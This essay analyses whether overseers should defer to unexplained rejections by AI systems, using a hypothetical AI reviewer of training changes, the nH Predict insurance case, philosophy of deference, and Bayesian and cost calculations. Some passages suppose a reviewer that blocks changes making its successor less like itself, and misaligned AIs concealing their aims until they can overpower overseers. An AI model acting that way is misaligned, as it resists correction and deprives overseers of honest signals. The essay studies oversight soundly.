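# Whether to Defer to an AI System's Unexplained Rejections

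## Unexplained rejections and the two ways to read them

AI systems now reject applicants, user requests and proposed plans on behalf of banks, insurers and software companies. Such a rejection is unexplained when the people in charge cannot inspect the system's reasons or cannot confirm that the reasons it gives are the real ones. They then have to judge what the rejection is evidence of. The system may have found a fault that they missed, or its criteria or aims may have departed from theirs, in which case the rejection may be one of the few outward signs of that departure. The problem is most serious for advanced AI, which may know more than the people judging its decisions, but it already arises with systems in everyday use.

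Suppose a company that develops AI models uses one of them to review every proposed change to how it trains the next. This reviewer has caught real mistakes before, including a few in changes that experienced engineers had approved. Now it blocks a change that the team considers routine. The engineers reread the change, repeat their tests and ask colleagues to look, but nobody finds a fault. The reviewer's output mentions a risk of instability late in training, but the engineers see no such risk in their results and can't tell whether that concern led to the block. Meanwhile, the training run is on hold. The company's head of training can accept or override the block, and is therefore the overseer, meaning the person or body with authority to decide what happens to the system's rejections.

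### Refusals, screening decisions and vetoes

How a system rejects something affects who is harmed by a mistake and who can notice it.

In a refusal, the system declines to do something itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It allows Claude to withhold its reasons for declining a task if Claude judges that prudent, provided Claude is open about the fact that it is not helping. It also favors declining or raising concerns over any more drastic step Claude might take on its own initiative. A refusal usually leaves the person who asked free to do the work or take it elsewhere.

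A person rejected by an institution's screening decision may have nowhere else to go. In a 2011 draft of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined every bank in the world turning down a seemingly excellent loan application, with nobody able to find out why, even in principle. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a June 2026 essay by the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, describes a real case. A subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long elderly patients would take to recover after a hospital stay, and to recommend how long to pay for their care. A Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool came into use. According to a lawsuit, fewer than one in five hundred patients appealed, but those who did won about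 nine times in ten. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate can't be used to estimate the error rate across all denials, but it does suggest that the denials deserved far more scrutiny than they received.

A veto stops other people from acting. The AI reviewer holds one, because its block prevents engineers from making a change they are able and willing to make. A rejection can gain this force without formal authority. UnitedHealth described nH Predict as a "care-support tool", which suggests that it gave advice. But as Cofone recounts, journalists at the health news outlet STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. That target turned a recommendation into something close to a veto on longer care. Similarly, if a company comes to do all its engineering through a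 single AI system, that system's refusal to write a piece of code stops the project just as a formal veto would.

### Why the overseer cannot check the reasons

A system is opaque when the people relying on it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Sometimes the obstacle is secrecy: a vendor invokes trade secrets, or an agency argues that disclosure would help people game the system. Sometimes the overseer lacks the training of a statistician or computer scientist. And sometimes no one can follow the computation, including the engineers who built the system. Cofone distinguishes these three obstacles and matches each to a remedy. The remedy for secrecy is to challenge its justification, and the remedy for a lack of training is an expert interpreter. When no one can follow the computation, partial disclosure is still possible, such as error rates and an account of how the developers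 tested the system. He considers secrecy the most consequential obstacle, and the nH Predict case supports his view. Using ordinary legal procedure, and without any advance in the science of neural networks, a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to produce policies, training materials and documents on its internal AI review board.

His argument has less force for the AI reviewer. The company built it and employs experts, so neither secrecy nor a lack of training is the problem. The remaining problem is what the philosopher Paul Humphreys named epistemic opacity. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, paraphrases this as the inability to survey the steps from a known input to a known output in time to decide. Given some months, the company might trace part of what led to the block, but it must decide about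 the training run sooner than that. Schliesser adds that human minds are often opaque to one another in this sense, and that physicists have relied on simulations whose workings they could not in practice follow. Opacity alone therefore does not discredit a rejection, just as it does not discredit an experienced colleague's hunch.

Schliesser concludes that answers without surveyable steps are fragile, and that at the frontier of research somebody very skilled has to check them. A rejection is harder to check than many other answers. A mathematician can go through a proof line by line without knowing how a machine found it, but the reviewer's block gives the engineers nothing comparable to check. It implies only that there is a fault somewhere, and if the engineers search and find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong places.

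A rejection can remain unexplained even when the AI system gives reasons for it. A language model will usually supply reasons on request, but those may not be the reasons that produced the decision, and experiments are needed to find out how often the two differ. This problem is easier to overlook than a missing explanation, because an overseer who receives a plausible explanation may stop looking for the real one.

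A system's aims are no easier to inspect than its reasons for any single decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends assuming that nobody can inspect or list the complete set of goals learned by any AI trained with current techniques. It classes this assumption as a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is true enough to reason with, because the methods needed to read a network's internal workings do not yet exist and behavioural tests would be inadequate. It calls for more theoretical research before anyone holds the assumption with high confidence for future systems.

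### The deference reading and the warning reading

On the deference reading, the training change has a real fault that the reviewer caught and the engineers missed. The reviewer may have taken in records of many earlier training runs and be responding to a pattern that no engineer has had time to notice. On the warning reading, the block is an early sign of a fault in the reviewer's criteria or aims, and the company should investigate the reviewer. People also use "warning" for an alarm about the rejected item, as when an engineer says the reviewer warned the team off the change, but that usage fits the deference reading. From here on, "warning" always means evidence about the AI system.

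The warning reading covers two different faults. One is a shallow error, in which a surface feature triggers the rejection. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that their loan applicant may have a first name that the system associates with people who do not pay their debts. Askell and Carlsmith likewise want Claude to avoid judging a request harmful because of "superficial features". The blocked training change might share a file name or a phrase with an earlier change that went badly.

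A deeper fault is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that differ from those of the people it should be serving. The reviewer might tend to block whatever would make the next model behave less like the reviewer, because its training happened to reinforce something close to that preference. It could do this without plotting, or even knowing that it has the preference. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that imperfect training may give current models mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the models being aware of it, so a sincere denial from the reviewer would be weak evidence. Misaligned aims can also be mundane. Cofone observes that a system predicting healthcare costs is optimising for something different from one predicting healthcare needs, and an institution that wanted to predict needs may have bought a system that predicts costs.

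How far the company should trust the reviewer's other decisions depends greatly on which fault it has. A shallow error makes the reviewer wrongly reject changes wherever the surface feature appears, and engineers can repair it once they find the trigger. If the fault is a misaligned aim, the approvals are also suspect, because a reviewer that blocks changes that conflict with its aim may also approve changes that serve that aim but that the company would not want.

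The deference reading is about the change and the warning reading is about the reviewer, so both can be true. A misaligned reviewer may block a change that really is dangerous. If the engineers eventually find the instability, they will know the block was right, but the reviewer could still be misaligned. If they find instead that a file name triggered the block, they will have learned something about the reviewer but still not know whether the change is safe.

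### Defer, override, or hold and investigate

Deference means acting on the rejection because the system made it, without an independent case for it. If the engineers find the instability themselves and drop the change, they are acting on their own evidence, even though the rejection showed them where to look. Overriding means going ahead with the change despite the rejection. The overseer can also postpone the decision while the company investigates the change, the reviewer, or both.

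Holding the change while the company investigates is a compromise that favors the block, because the change stays out of the training run in the meantime, as it would under a block. A hold gradually becomes deference unless the company sets a deadline or decides in advance what finding would release the change.

People can override a rejection only if those with formal authority are free to use it and the system lets the override stand. A target like the one for nH Predict leaves clinical staff little room to disagree with the tool. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning, partly because its values may have undetected flaws. A reviewer that met this standard could object firmly to the training change, but it would not sabotage the change once the overseer had approved it.

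### When the system knows more than its overseers

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term Vingean uncertainty, after the writer Vernor Vinge, for the difficulty of predicting what an agent more capable than oneself will do. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could have played as well as it did. Yet people had good reason to trust moves they did not understand, because they knew Deep Blue was trying to win and could see how each game ended. The AI reviewer's aims, by contrast, are in doubt, and a blocked change never runs, so there is no outcome to show whether the block was right.

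When overseers know more than the system, a rejection that makes no sense to them is usually a mistake, and they can often show why. As the system overtakes them, more of its correct rejections will also make no sense to them. These are the rejections where it can help most, since overseers don't need help rejecting what they would have rejected anyway. But a misaligned system can look the same, because it can also reject things in which overseers find no fault while making many sensible rejections.

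Concealment would make the two even harder to tell apart. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* considers the premise that misaligned AIs will not reveal their misalignment until they are confident they can overpower the weaker intelligence. It cites evidence that current AIs have situational awareness, a grasp of their own circumstances, and the argument that an intelligent system will not reveal misalignment when doing so would put it at a disadvantage. If the premise holds, strange rejections are more likely to expose a clumsy misaligned system than a careful one, and the absence of strange rejections does not show that a reviewer's aims are sound.

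Bostrom made an early case for deferring in *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it as a heuristic that humanity should defer to a superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability in almost every field) whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs. The reasoning is hard to resist as far as it goes, since a person who knows that another's beliefs are more accurate but keeps their own will be wrong more often.

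Bostrom (2008) makes the same point in a short earlier essay, *Everything*. He says he would defer to the beliefs of his future self if he knew them, provided that this self was better informed and at least as rational. He would also defer to experts who know more than he does, if they are unbiased and give their honest opinion. He calls this condition "a big one" because he often has reason to doubt that other people meet it.

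In the AI reviewer's case, the proviso matters most. Bostrom's principle is about beliefs, but blocking a change is an act, which depends on the reviewer's aims as well as its beliefs. The reviewer's superior knowledge is a reason to believe it about what the change would do to the next model, but not to accept its standard for which results are bad. The overseer also learns the reviewer's factual beliefs only through its output, so relying on them means relying on its honesty. An overseer can therefore grant that the reviewer knows far more about training than anyone at the company and still not know whether to defer to it.

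Overseers may not be able to stay undecided. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that avoiding deference becomes uncompetitive and then infeasible as systems grow more capable. The deference it discusses is much broader than accepting one block, since AIs would do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. For that to go well, the post argues, the AIs must not be scheming against the people who rely on them, and they must be aligned and competent even on messy work that is very hard to check. It recommends handing over to systems only slightly above the minimum capability for the job, in part because less capable systems are less likely to be schemers and are easier to oversee. The company faces the same trade-off when it chooses a reviewer,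 since a more capable model may find more faults but be harder to vet.

The company does have the reviewer's record of past catches and its engineers' own judgment of the change. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) holds that a person should count an AI's output as one reason alongside their own reasons, not as a replacement for them. How much it should count depends on what a good record can establish about a decision nobody can explain.

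## Whether a good record can justify deference without reasons

The best argument for deferring to the AI reviewer's block is that people already defer to experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. Patients take drugs without understanding how the doctor reached the diagnosis, and families evacuate when forecasters predict a hurricane. In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) uses this practice to defend opaque AI, starting from the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 argument that a layperson can have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons, even if the layperson could never assess them. On this view, transparency matters mainly as a proxy for trustworthiness. If an institution can establish trustworthiness another way, as medical boards do for doctors, people may use an opaque system even when the stakes are high.

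Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions to machines. An opaque system is a candidate for deference only if neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale required, no transparent model could do it as well, and nobody can explain the system in the time available. The last condition excludes systems that are opaque because someone is unwilling to spend resources on explaining them, so a vendor's trade secrecy would not qualify. The company's reviewer meets that condition, because tracing the block would take months. It may not meet the first, since the engineers still review training changes themselves.

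*Putting explainable AI in context* recounts a similar argument about medical AI. The philosopher Alex John London holds that doctors often have only fragmentary knowledge of causes, and that carefully testing a treatment's results matters more than explaining how it works. His critics reply that a system that detects only correlations is dangerous without an explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin adds that an interpretable model could in principle replace any model that can't be explained. London answers that interpretable models often take far longer to train.

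*Computational reliabilism* is a more general theory of the same kind. *From understanding to justifying*, which discusses forensic evidence, defines it as the view that an output is better justified if it comes from a reliable process, even one that sometimes errs. Evidence of reliability includes the algorithm's past results and the methods, standards and practices people follow to design, use and maintain it. The evidence besides past results matters because, the philosopher Duede argues, neither the success of deep learning in science nor one model's past performance on new data can by itself justify belief that the model is reliable. Past successes support a prediction about the next case only if that case resembles the earlier ones. A reviewer that has caught forty badly chosen learning rates may still judge a change to the training data poorly.

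Ross concedes that certifying an AI system is harder than certifying a doctor. People trust medical boards because of their long history of success, and AI has no such history. Ross tentatively suggests measuring an AI system's experience in epochs, which are complete passes through its training data. This is a poor substitute, because repeated passes over the same data give people no new outcomes against which to check the system. Unexplained verdicts also make expertise harder for laypeople to recognise. Boyd (2023), in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse*, points out that non-experts recognise experts partly by the reasons they give and how they respond to criticism. Without those, it is hard to tell a real expert from a specialist working outside their field. The AI reviewer might also issue blocks outside its competence, and people would struggle to distinguish them from its other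 blocks.

### Regularity and feedback

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed a test for when to trust an expert's intuition, meaning a judgment that the expert cannot fully explain. Kahneman had long studied the errors of expert judgment and Klein the skill of people such as firefighters, yet they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that cues the expert can observe are reliably associated with certain outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders can often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters mostly cannot, even when they feel confident.

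These conditions justify deference more for some of the reviewer's blocks than for others. Some configuration errors follow regular patterns and crash a training run within hours, so anyone who lets one through soon finds out. A slow shift in how the finished model treats its users is much harder to learn about, because it may appear only after release and have many possible causes. The same reviewer could therefore deserve trust when it blocks a change that might cause such a crash, but very little when it blocks one that might cause such a shift.

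A machine can get far more practice than a person, but what it learns depends on the feedback it receives. If the reviewer's developers rewarded it for blocks that senior engineers later endorsed, it learned to predict endorsement, which is different from predicting failure. Because blocked changes never run, the reviewer also lacks the feedback that would improve its blocks, and a track record for its rejections is hard to build.

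### Preemption and its critics

Even if the reviewer meets both conditions, the head of training still has to decide what to do with the team's own view that the change is safe. According to *preemption*, an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for authority over action. When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, her decision is supposed to settle what they do, and they defeat the purpose if they keep weighing the arguments they brought to her. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* states a version for AI, in which the output of a recognised and reliable AI authority replaces the user's own reasons for or against a claim.

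The main support for preemption is the track-record argument, which holds that mixing in a less reliable judgment adds errors. Suppose the reviewer judges 100 changes and gets 95 right, while the engineers get 85 right, and the two never err on the same change. They then disagree on 20 changes, and the reviewer is right about 15 of those. If the company always sides with the reviewer, it makes 5 errors. If it sides with the engineers in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, it makes 10 on average.

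The argument's weak point is the phrase "chosen at random". If the engineers can identify a group of disagreements in which they are right more often than not, the company does better by overriding the reviewer in those cases. So the argument shows only that overseers should not override a better judge unless they have some way of telling when it is wrong.

Lange thinks the standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. One concerns *uncritical deference*. No authority considers everything, but users of a very accurate system may assume that it has already considered their reasons. An engineer who knows that a colleague replaced a faulty data file last week might not mention it, assuming the reviewer already knew. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations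 without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning. This is evidence of a real danger, but a defender of preemption can reply that the view recommends deference only to systems that really are more reliable.

This reply is weaker against the objection from *entrenchment*. People who have let an authority's judgments replace their own have little means of discovering that the authority is corrupt. AI systems can make this worse by shaping what their users see. If the reviewer also summarises test results for the engineers, they will be relying on its account of the evidence about its own blocks. For an overseer worried about misalignment, this is the most serious of Lange's objections, because preemption removes the independent judgment needed to notice the misalignment.

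Preemption can also deprive people of their own basis for belief. A doctor who accepts an opaque diagnosis in place of her own reasoning does not understand why it holds. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* likewise argues that reliable but opaque systems undermine what doctors know in high-stakes settings. The engineers can keep their analysis on file while they act on the block, so the loss need not be total. But an unexplained block does not show them how to repair the change or which similar changes to avoid.

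Lange's remaining worry is that AI systems lack *signs of failure*. A human expert working beyond her competence may hesitate, contradict herself or depart from her field's accepted methods. Lange writes that AI authorities show no hesitation or self-doubt and have no accessible reasoning. This is too strong for language models, which often hedge and can produce pages of apparent reasoning. But a hedge helps an overseer only if it appears more often when the model is wrong, and the company would have to measure whether it does.

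### Weighing a rejection with other evidence

Philosophers call Lange's alternative, which counts an AI's output as one reason among others, the total-evidence view. He turns it into a rule with a default. The user defers unless one of four things is true:

- The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
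- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. Some preemptionists also let a person stop deferring on learning that the authority is unreliable, and when none of the four conditions applies, a user does what a preemptionist would do. The main difference is that Lange's rule requires users to keep considering their own reasons and practicing their skills, because otherwise they would never notice that a condition applied.

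An overseer who has little evidence gains little by weighing all of it. If a loan officer sees an unexplained denial, has no other information about the applicant and knows of no errors in the system, weighing all the evidence means accepting the denial. The fourth condition is also hard to apply to an opaque system, because the officer cannot tell whether a fact in the applicant's file was decisive or played no part.

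The engineers are better placed because the tests they ran after the block are evidence the reviewer could not have had at the time. How much their clean results count depends on how likely the tests were to expose a fault. A short test would probably reveal an error that crashes the run early, but it could easily miss an instability that develops only late in a full-scale run, which is the risk the reviewer mentioned. A clean short test therefore hardly weakens the case for a block based on that risk.

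Lange concludes that few current systems easily qualify as authorities. A system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, ongoing reliability checks and a way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. Narrow medical-imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation. A general-purpose model that reviews every kind of training change would need much more validation.

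### Trusting a system on some questions only

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deferring to someone as preferring to make decisions using their opinions rather than your own. Older theories required you to match an expert's probabilities exactly, but this leads to contradictions when experts are unsure of their own expertise. The paper replaces this requirement with a weaker one called total trust. If you learn that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at or above a given threshold, your own estimate should be too. Trust can also be local, meaning that the condition holds for some subjects and not others.

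*Local Trust*, a post based on that work, illustrates the condition with a weather forecaster called Alice. You think there is a 40% chance of rain. Alice will report one of four probabilities:

| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Alice is slightly overconfident when she forecasts a 75% chance of rain, but you would still do better to let her decide your bets than to decide them without her forecast. A bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it does not is worth accepting only if the chance of rain is above 72%. On your own, you would decline it and gain nothing. Alice would accept it at both 75% and 100%, for an average gain of $1.20. If you hear her forecast first and correct her 75% to 70%, you accept only when she forecasts 100%, and your average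 gain rises to about $1.87. This is a counterexample to the preemptionist's claim that partial deference always lowers accuracy, but it applies only to someone who knows how the expert tends to err.

The company therefore needs to know how often the reviewer's blocks are wrong, which its overall record can hide. Suppose the reviewer has judged 1,000 changes and blocked 20. If all its approvals were right but 12 of its blocks were wrong, it was right 98.8% of the time even though most of its blocks were mistakes. The company would then have good reason to trust its approvals but very little reason to trust its blocks. The company may also need to distinguish between kinds of block, trusting those for configuration errors but not those that concern the next model's character.

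### Whether a machine can be an authority

Some philosophers deny that AI systems are the right kind of thing to defer to. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems lack the relation to understanding and the intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They hold that a person who uses such a system well can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. According to a summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice, they still grant AI systems themselves "weak authority in certain contexts".

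According to Bell (2026) in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Rico Hauswald defines an epistemic authority by its function, as anything that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that a person should believe it. The authority doesn't need beliefs or intentions of its own. Bell objects that the rings of a tree would then be an authority on its age, which reduces authority to mere reliability. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) say that comparing AI with experts was meant to prove only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

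A misaligned reviewer's reliability might change with the subject or with what it stood to gain. This possibility matters more to the company than whether the reviewer counts as an "expert", and the tree-ring case leaves it out. What people conclude from a tree's rings has no effect on the rings, so nobody needs to ask whether the tree understands its age. If the reviewer were like a tree, reliability alone would be enough for the overseer.

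Another objection concerns who answers for a mistake. Sparrow argues in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. Koskinen sees a related gap in research in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, since scientists who depend on work they cannot check normally rely on colleagues who can be held accountable. These arguments don't make the reviewer's blocks any less accurate, but they do bear on what the company should arrange before it defers, starting with a named person who answers for those blocks.

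### When doctor and machine disagree

Doctors face a version of the overseer's choice when a diagnostic system contradicts them. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on whether they then need an explanation. One side questions whether patients can trust their lives to decisions that nobody can trace. The other replies that doctors don't need each recommendation explained if they are satisfied that the system is accurate. But the system's general accuracy doesn't show that it is right about the particular patient. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* reports a definition of trust in a medical algorithm as relying on it while monitoring it less closely. By this definition, a doctor can ordinarily trust a system and still go back to checking it when they disagree.

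In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022), Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed that treatment go ahead when the doctor and the system agree, and that a second doctor give an opinion when they don't. This keeps a person responsible for the decision and saves scarce expert time for contested cases, but it doesn't catch errors that the first doctor and the system share.

A second opinion is less informative than it seems when the AI system really can detect things that people can't. If a system has found a pattern in scans that no radiologist can see, the second radiologist will probably agree with the first, and both will be wrong. The engineers have already sought a second opinion by asking colleagues to review the blocked change. The colleagues' agreement is good evidence that the change has no faults that engineers can find, but only weak evidence against other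 faults.

Ross suggests checking a rejection against other models. If several opaque models with different designs and training data agree, that is some evidence that the rejection is correct. The differences matter more than the number of models, because five models trained on much the same data could repeat one mistake, and copies of the reviewer might share whatever preference led to the block.

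### Rejections that rest on values

So far the block has rested on a factual claim, such as whether training will become unstable. Other rejections depend on a standard of what is bad. A language model may refuse a request because it counts the likely result as harmful, and the reviewer may block a change because the next model would be blunter with users. Philosophers who write about *moral testimony*, the practice of taking someone's word on a moral question, disagree about whether deferring on moral questions is like deferring on factual ones. Most people see nothing odd in believing that a substance is toxic because a chemist says so, but many find something wrong with believing that eating meat is immoral just because a wise friend says so.

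Alison Hills argues that even if a friend passes on moral knowledge, the person who defers does not understand why an act is wrong, and so cannot apply the reason to other cases. Sarah McGrath points to the lack of an independent check on moral judgment. People can find a good weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains, but no comparable event reveals who is right about ethics. Paulina Sliwa defends moral testimony, noting that people often do well to take moral advice, for instance when their own interests might bias them.

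McGrath's point is the strongest objection to deferring on the basis of a good record. The company has to score the reviewer's past value judgments by some standard, and in practice it will use its own. A high score then shows that the reviewer has agreed with the company so far, not that the reviewer's standard is better when they disagree. Sliwa's point still gives the company a reason to reconsider its decision, perhaps with people who have no stake in it, because commercial pressure may tempt it to approve changes that it would condemn in a competitor. But this isn't a reason to accept the reviewer's standard without an explanation, since the same disagreement would be expected if the reviewer's values had departed from the company's. Ross also keeps people in the process to make value judgments, however trustworthy the system is.

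The company can't tell whether an unexplained block rests on the reviewer's forecast or on its preferences. It can partly solve this by asking the reviewer for forecasts as well as verdicts. It can score forecasts such as "The chance of instability after step 400,000 is 30%" over many runs, at least for changes that go ahead, and decide for itself whether a 30% risk is worth taking. Deference works the same way in Dorst and colleagues' account, where a person adopts the expert's probabilities but keeps their own preferences. The company still has to rely on the reviewer's honesty, since the reviewer could stop a change by overstating the risk.

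## How much one rejection should change an overseer's mind

A surprising claim gives listeners reason to revise their beliefs about both the claim and the person making it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do this. Participants read claims attributed to different sources. For example, either a nurse or a drug addict said that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Unexpected claims lowered participants' trust in the source, and the less they trusted a source, the less its claims persuaded them.

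The AI reviewer's block is evidence about both the change and the reviewer. How strongly it bears on each depends on how often the reviewer makes mistakes. The company can learn this only by checking the reviewer's decisions against outcomes or independent judgments. The figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

### One block, two conclusions

Suppose the company's engineers propose 1,000 training changes and 50 of them are harmful, so the base rate of harm is 5%. A sound reviewer rejects 90% of the harmful changes (its detection rate) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-rejection rate). A faulty reviewer rejects 10% of all changes, harmful or not. Before the rejection, the company thinks there is a 90% chance that its reviewer is sound.

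*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* calls a source like the faulty reviewer a "randomizer", because its reports are equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model unreliable sources this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found experimental support for Bovens and Hartmann's model as a description of how people revise their trust in a source.

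Suppose twenty companies are in this position, each with 1,000 proposed changes. Eighteen have sound reviewers, which together reject 810 harmful changes and 855 harmless ones. The other two have faulty reviewers, which together reject 10 harmful changes and 190 harmless ones. Of the 1,865 rejections, 820 are of harmful changes and 1,665 come from sound reviewers. A company that knows only that its reviewer has rejected a change should therefore raise its estimate of the chance of harm from 5% to about 44%, and lower its estimate of the chance that its reviewer is sound from 90% to about 89%.

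Bayes' rule gives the same answers and makes it easier to see where they come from. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes trials of the rule at the CIA, where he was an analyst. He writes it as R = P × L, where P is the odds of one hypothesis against another before the new evidence and R is the odds afterwards. L is the likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

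A 5% chance of harm is odds of 1 to 19. If the change is harmful, the chance of a rejection is 82% (90% × 90% for a sound reviewer plus 10% × 10% for a faulty one). If the change is harmless, the chance is 5.5% (90% × 5% plus 10% × 10%). The likelihood ratio is 82 divided by 5.5, or about 14.9, which raises the odds of harm from 1/19 to about 0.78, a probability of 44%.

The prior odds that the reviewer is sound are 9 to 1. A sound reviewer rejects 9.25% of all changes and a faulty one rejects 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.925, and one rejection lowers the odds only to about 8.3 to 1. The two kinds of reviewer differ greatly in which changes they reject, but the company can't use that difference until it knows whether this change is harmful.

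This calculation assumes that changes are no more likely to be harmful when the reviewer is faulty. If the same AI model both reviewed changes and wrote many of them, one misaligned aim could affect both jobs, and the assumption would fail.

### When careful review has found no fault

The calculation so far leaves out the engineers' own careful review, which found no fault in the change. Suppose only 0.5% of changes that pass such a review are harmful. The prior odds of harm are then 1 to 199, and multiplying them by 14.9 gives a probability of harm of about 7%. The rejection is also stronger evidence that the reviewer is faulty. A sound reviewer would reject only about 5.4% of these changes, while a faulty one would reject 10%. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.54, and the chance that the reviewer is sound drops from 90% to 83%.

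The table divides the probability after one rejection among the four possible combinations.

| Explanation of the rejection | 5% of changes harmful | 0.5% of changes harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reviewer, harmful change | 43% | 7% |
| Sound reviewer, harmless change | 46% | 76% |
| Faulty reviewer, harmful change | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Faulty reviewer, harmless change | 10% | 17% |

In both columns, the most likely explanation is an ordinary false rejection by a sound reviewer. An overseer who feels obliged to choose between the deference reading and the warning reading leaves out this explanation and will overestimate how likely both are. Engineers who have carefully reviewed the change are probably right that it is harmless, but they would be wrong to conclude that the reviewer is probably broken.

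The 7% figure assumes that a sound reviewer catches 90% of the harmful changes that the engineers missed. Those changes may be unusually hard for the reviewer to catch too. If it catches only half of them, the chance of harm after a block is about 4%. If it can detect patterns that people can't see, 7% may still be right. The company therefore needs to know how well the reviewer does on changes that have already passed human review, which its overall detection rate does not show.

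People can also distrust a surprising report too much. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who said in 1962 that they had seen objects resembling medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to ship such missiles would have doubted the refugees, but the missiles were there. In the reviewer's case, a 7% chance of harm is low but still about fourteen times the chance before the block. The same rejection can both lower the company's trust in its reviewer and give it good reason to look at the change again.

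### How rejections add up

A series of rejections can reveal much more about the reviewer than one can. Suppose it judges 100 changes that have all passed careful human review. Each rejection multiplies the odds that it is sound by about 0.54. Each acceptance multiplies them by about 1.05, because a sound reviewer accepts such changes slightly more often than a faulty one does. After k rejections in 100 decisions, the odds are:

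9 × 0.5425^k × 1.0508^(100 − k)

| Rejections in 100 | Chance that the reviewer is sound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 98% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 15 | 6% |

After ten rejections, the company should still think its reviewer is more likely sound than not, even though ten is the average for a faulty reviewer, because the company started out strongly expecting the reviewer to be sound. A company that started out 50% confident that its reviewer was sound would be down to 16% after the same ten rejections, and one that started at 99% would still be at 95%. Overseers with different starting points can therefore disagree about a record without either having misread it. Some decision rules avoid the need for a full prior by planning for the worst case.

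Once the overseer has lost trust in the reviewer, another rejection is little evidence about the change either. After 15 rejections in 100, one more raises the chance of harm only from 0.5% to about 0.8%.

These figures assume that, once we know whether the reviewer is sound or faulty, one rejection doesn't make the next more or less likely. If all 15 rejections were of near-identical versions of one change, the company would have seen only 86 separate decisions, one of them a rejection, and the chance that the reviewer was sound would be above 99%. Someone therefore has to work out how many separate decisions the rejections represent before counting them.

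The record can also go out of date. Zlotnick points out that a hypothesis about a government's current policy changes slightly from month to month, so older evidence gradually becomes less relevant. Retraining the reviewer can make its record less relevant at once, because the old version's record matters only to the extent that the new version behaves like it.

A company with several reviewers can learn more from the same changes. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012) describes a method that simultaneously estimates which claims are true and which sources are reliable. Claims from reliable sources count for more, and sources that make more correct claims are rated higher. Applied to reviewers, the method could show that one of them often rejects changes that the others, weighted by their reliability, accept. But if most reviewers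 share a mistake, the method would rate the one that dissents as unreliable.

### Choosing between deferring and overriding

The probability of harm doesn't by itself settle what to do with the change, since one kind of mistake may cost far more than the other. Let H be the cost of letting a harmful change through and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. If p is the chance that the change is harmful, overriding has an expected cost of p × H, and deferring has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Deferring is cheaper when:

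p > B / (B + H)

Suppose a harmful change would ruin a training run and cost the company $2 million, while blocking a harmless change would lose an improvement worth $200,000. The company should then defer to a block if the chance of harm is above about 9%. If nobody has reviewed the change, the chance of harm after a block is 44%, so the company should defer. If the change has passed careful review, the chance is 7%, so the company should override the block. In that case, overriding has an expected cost of about $139,000, compared with $186,000 for deferring.

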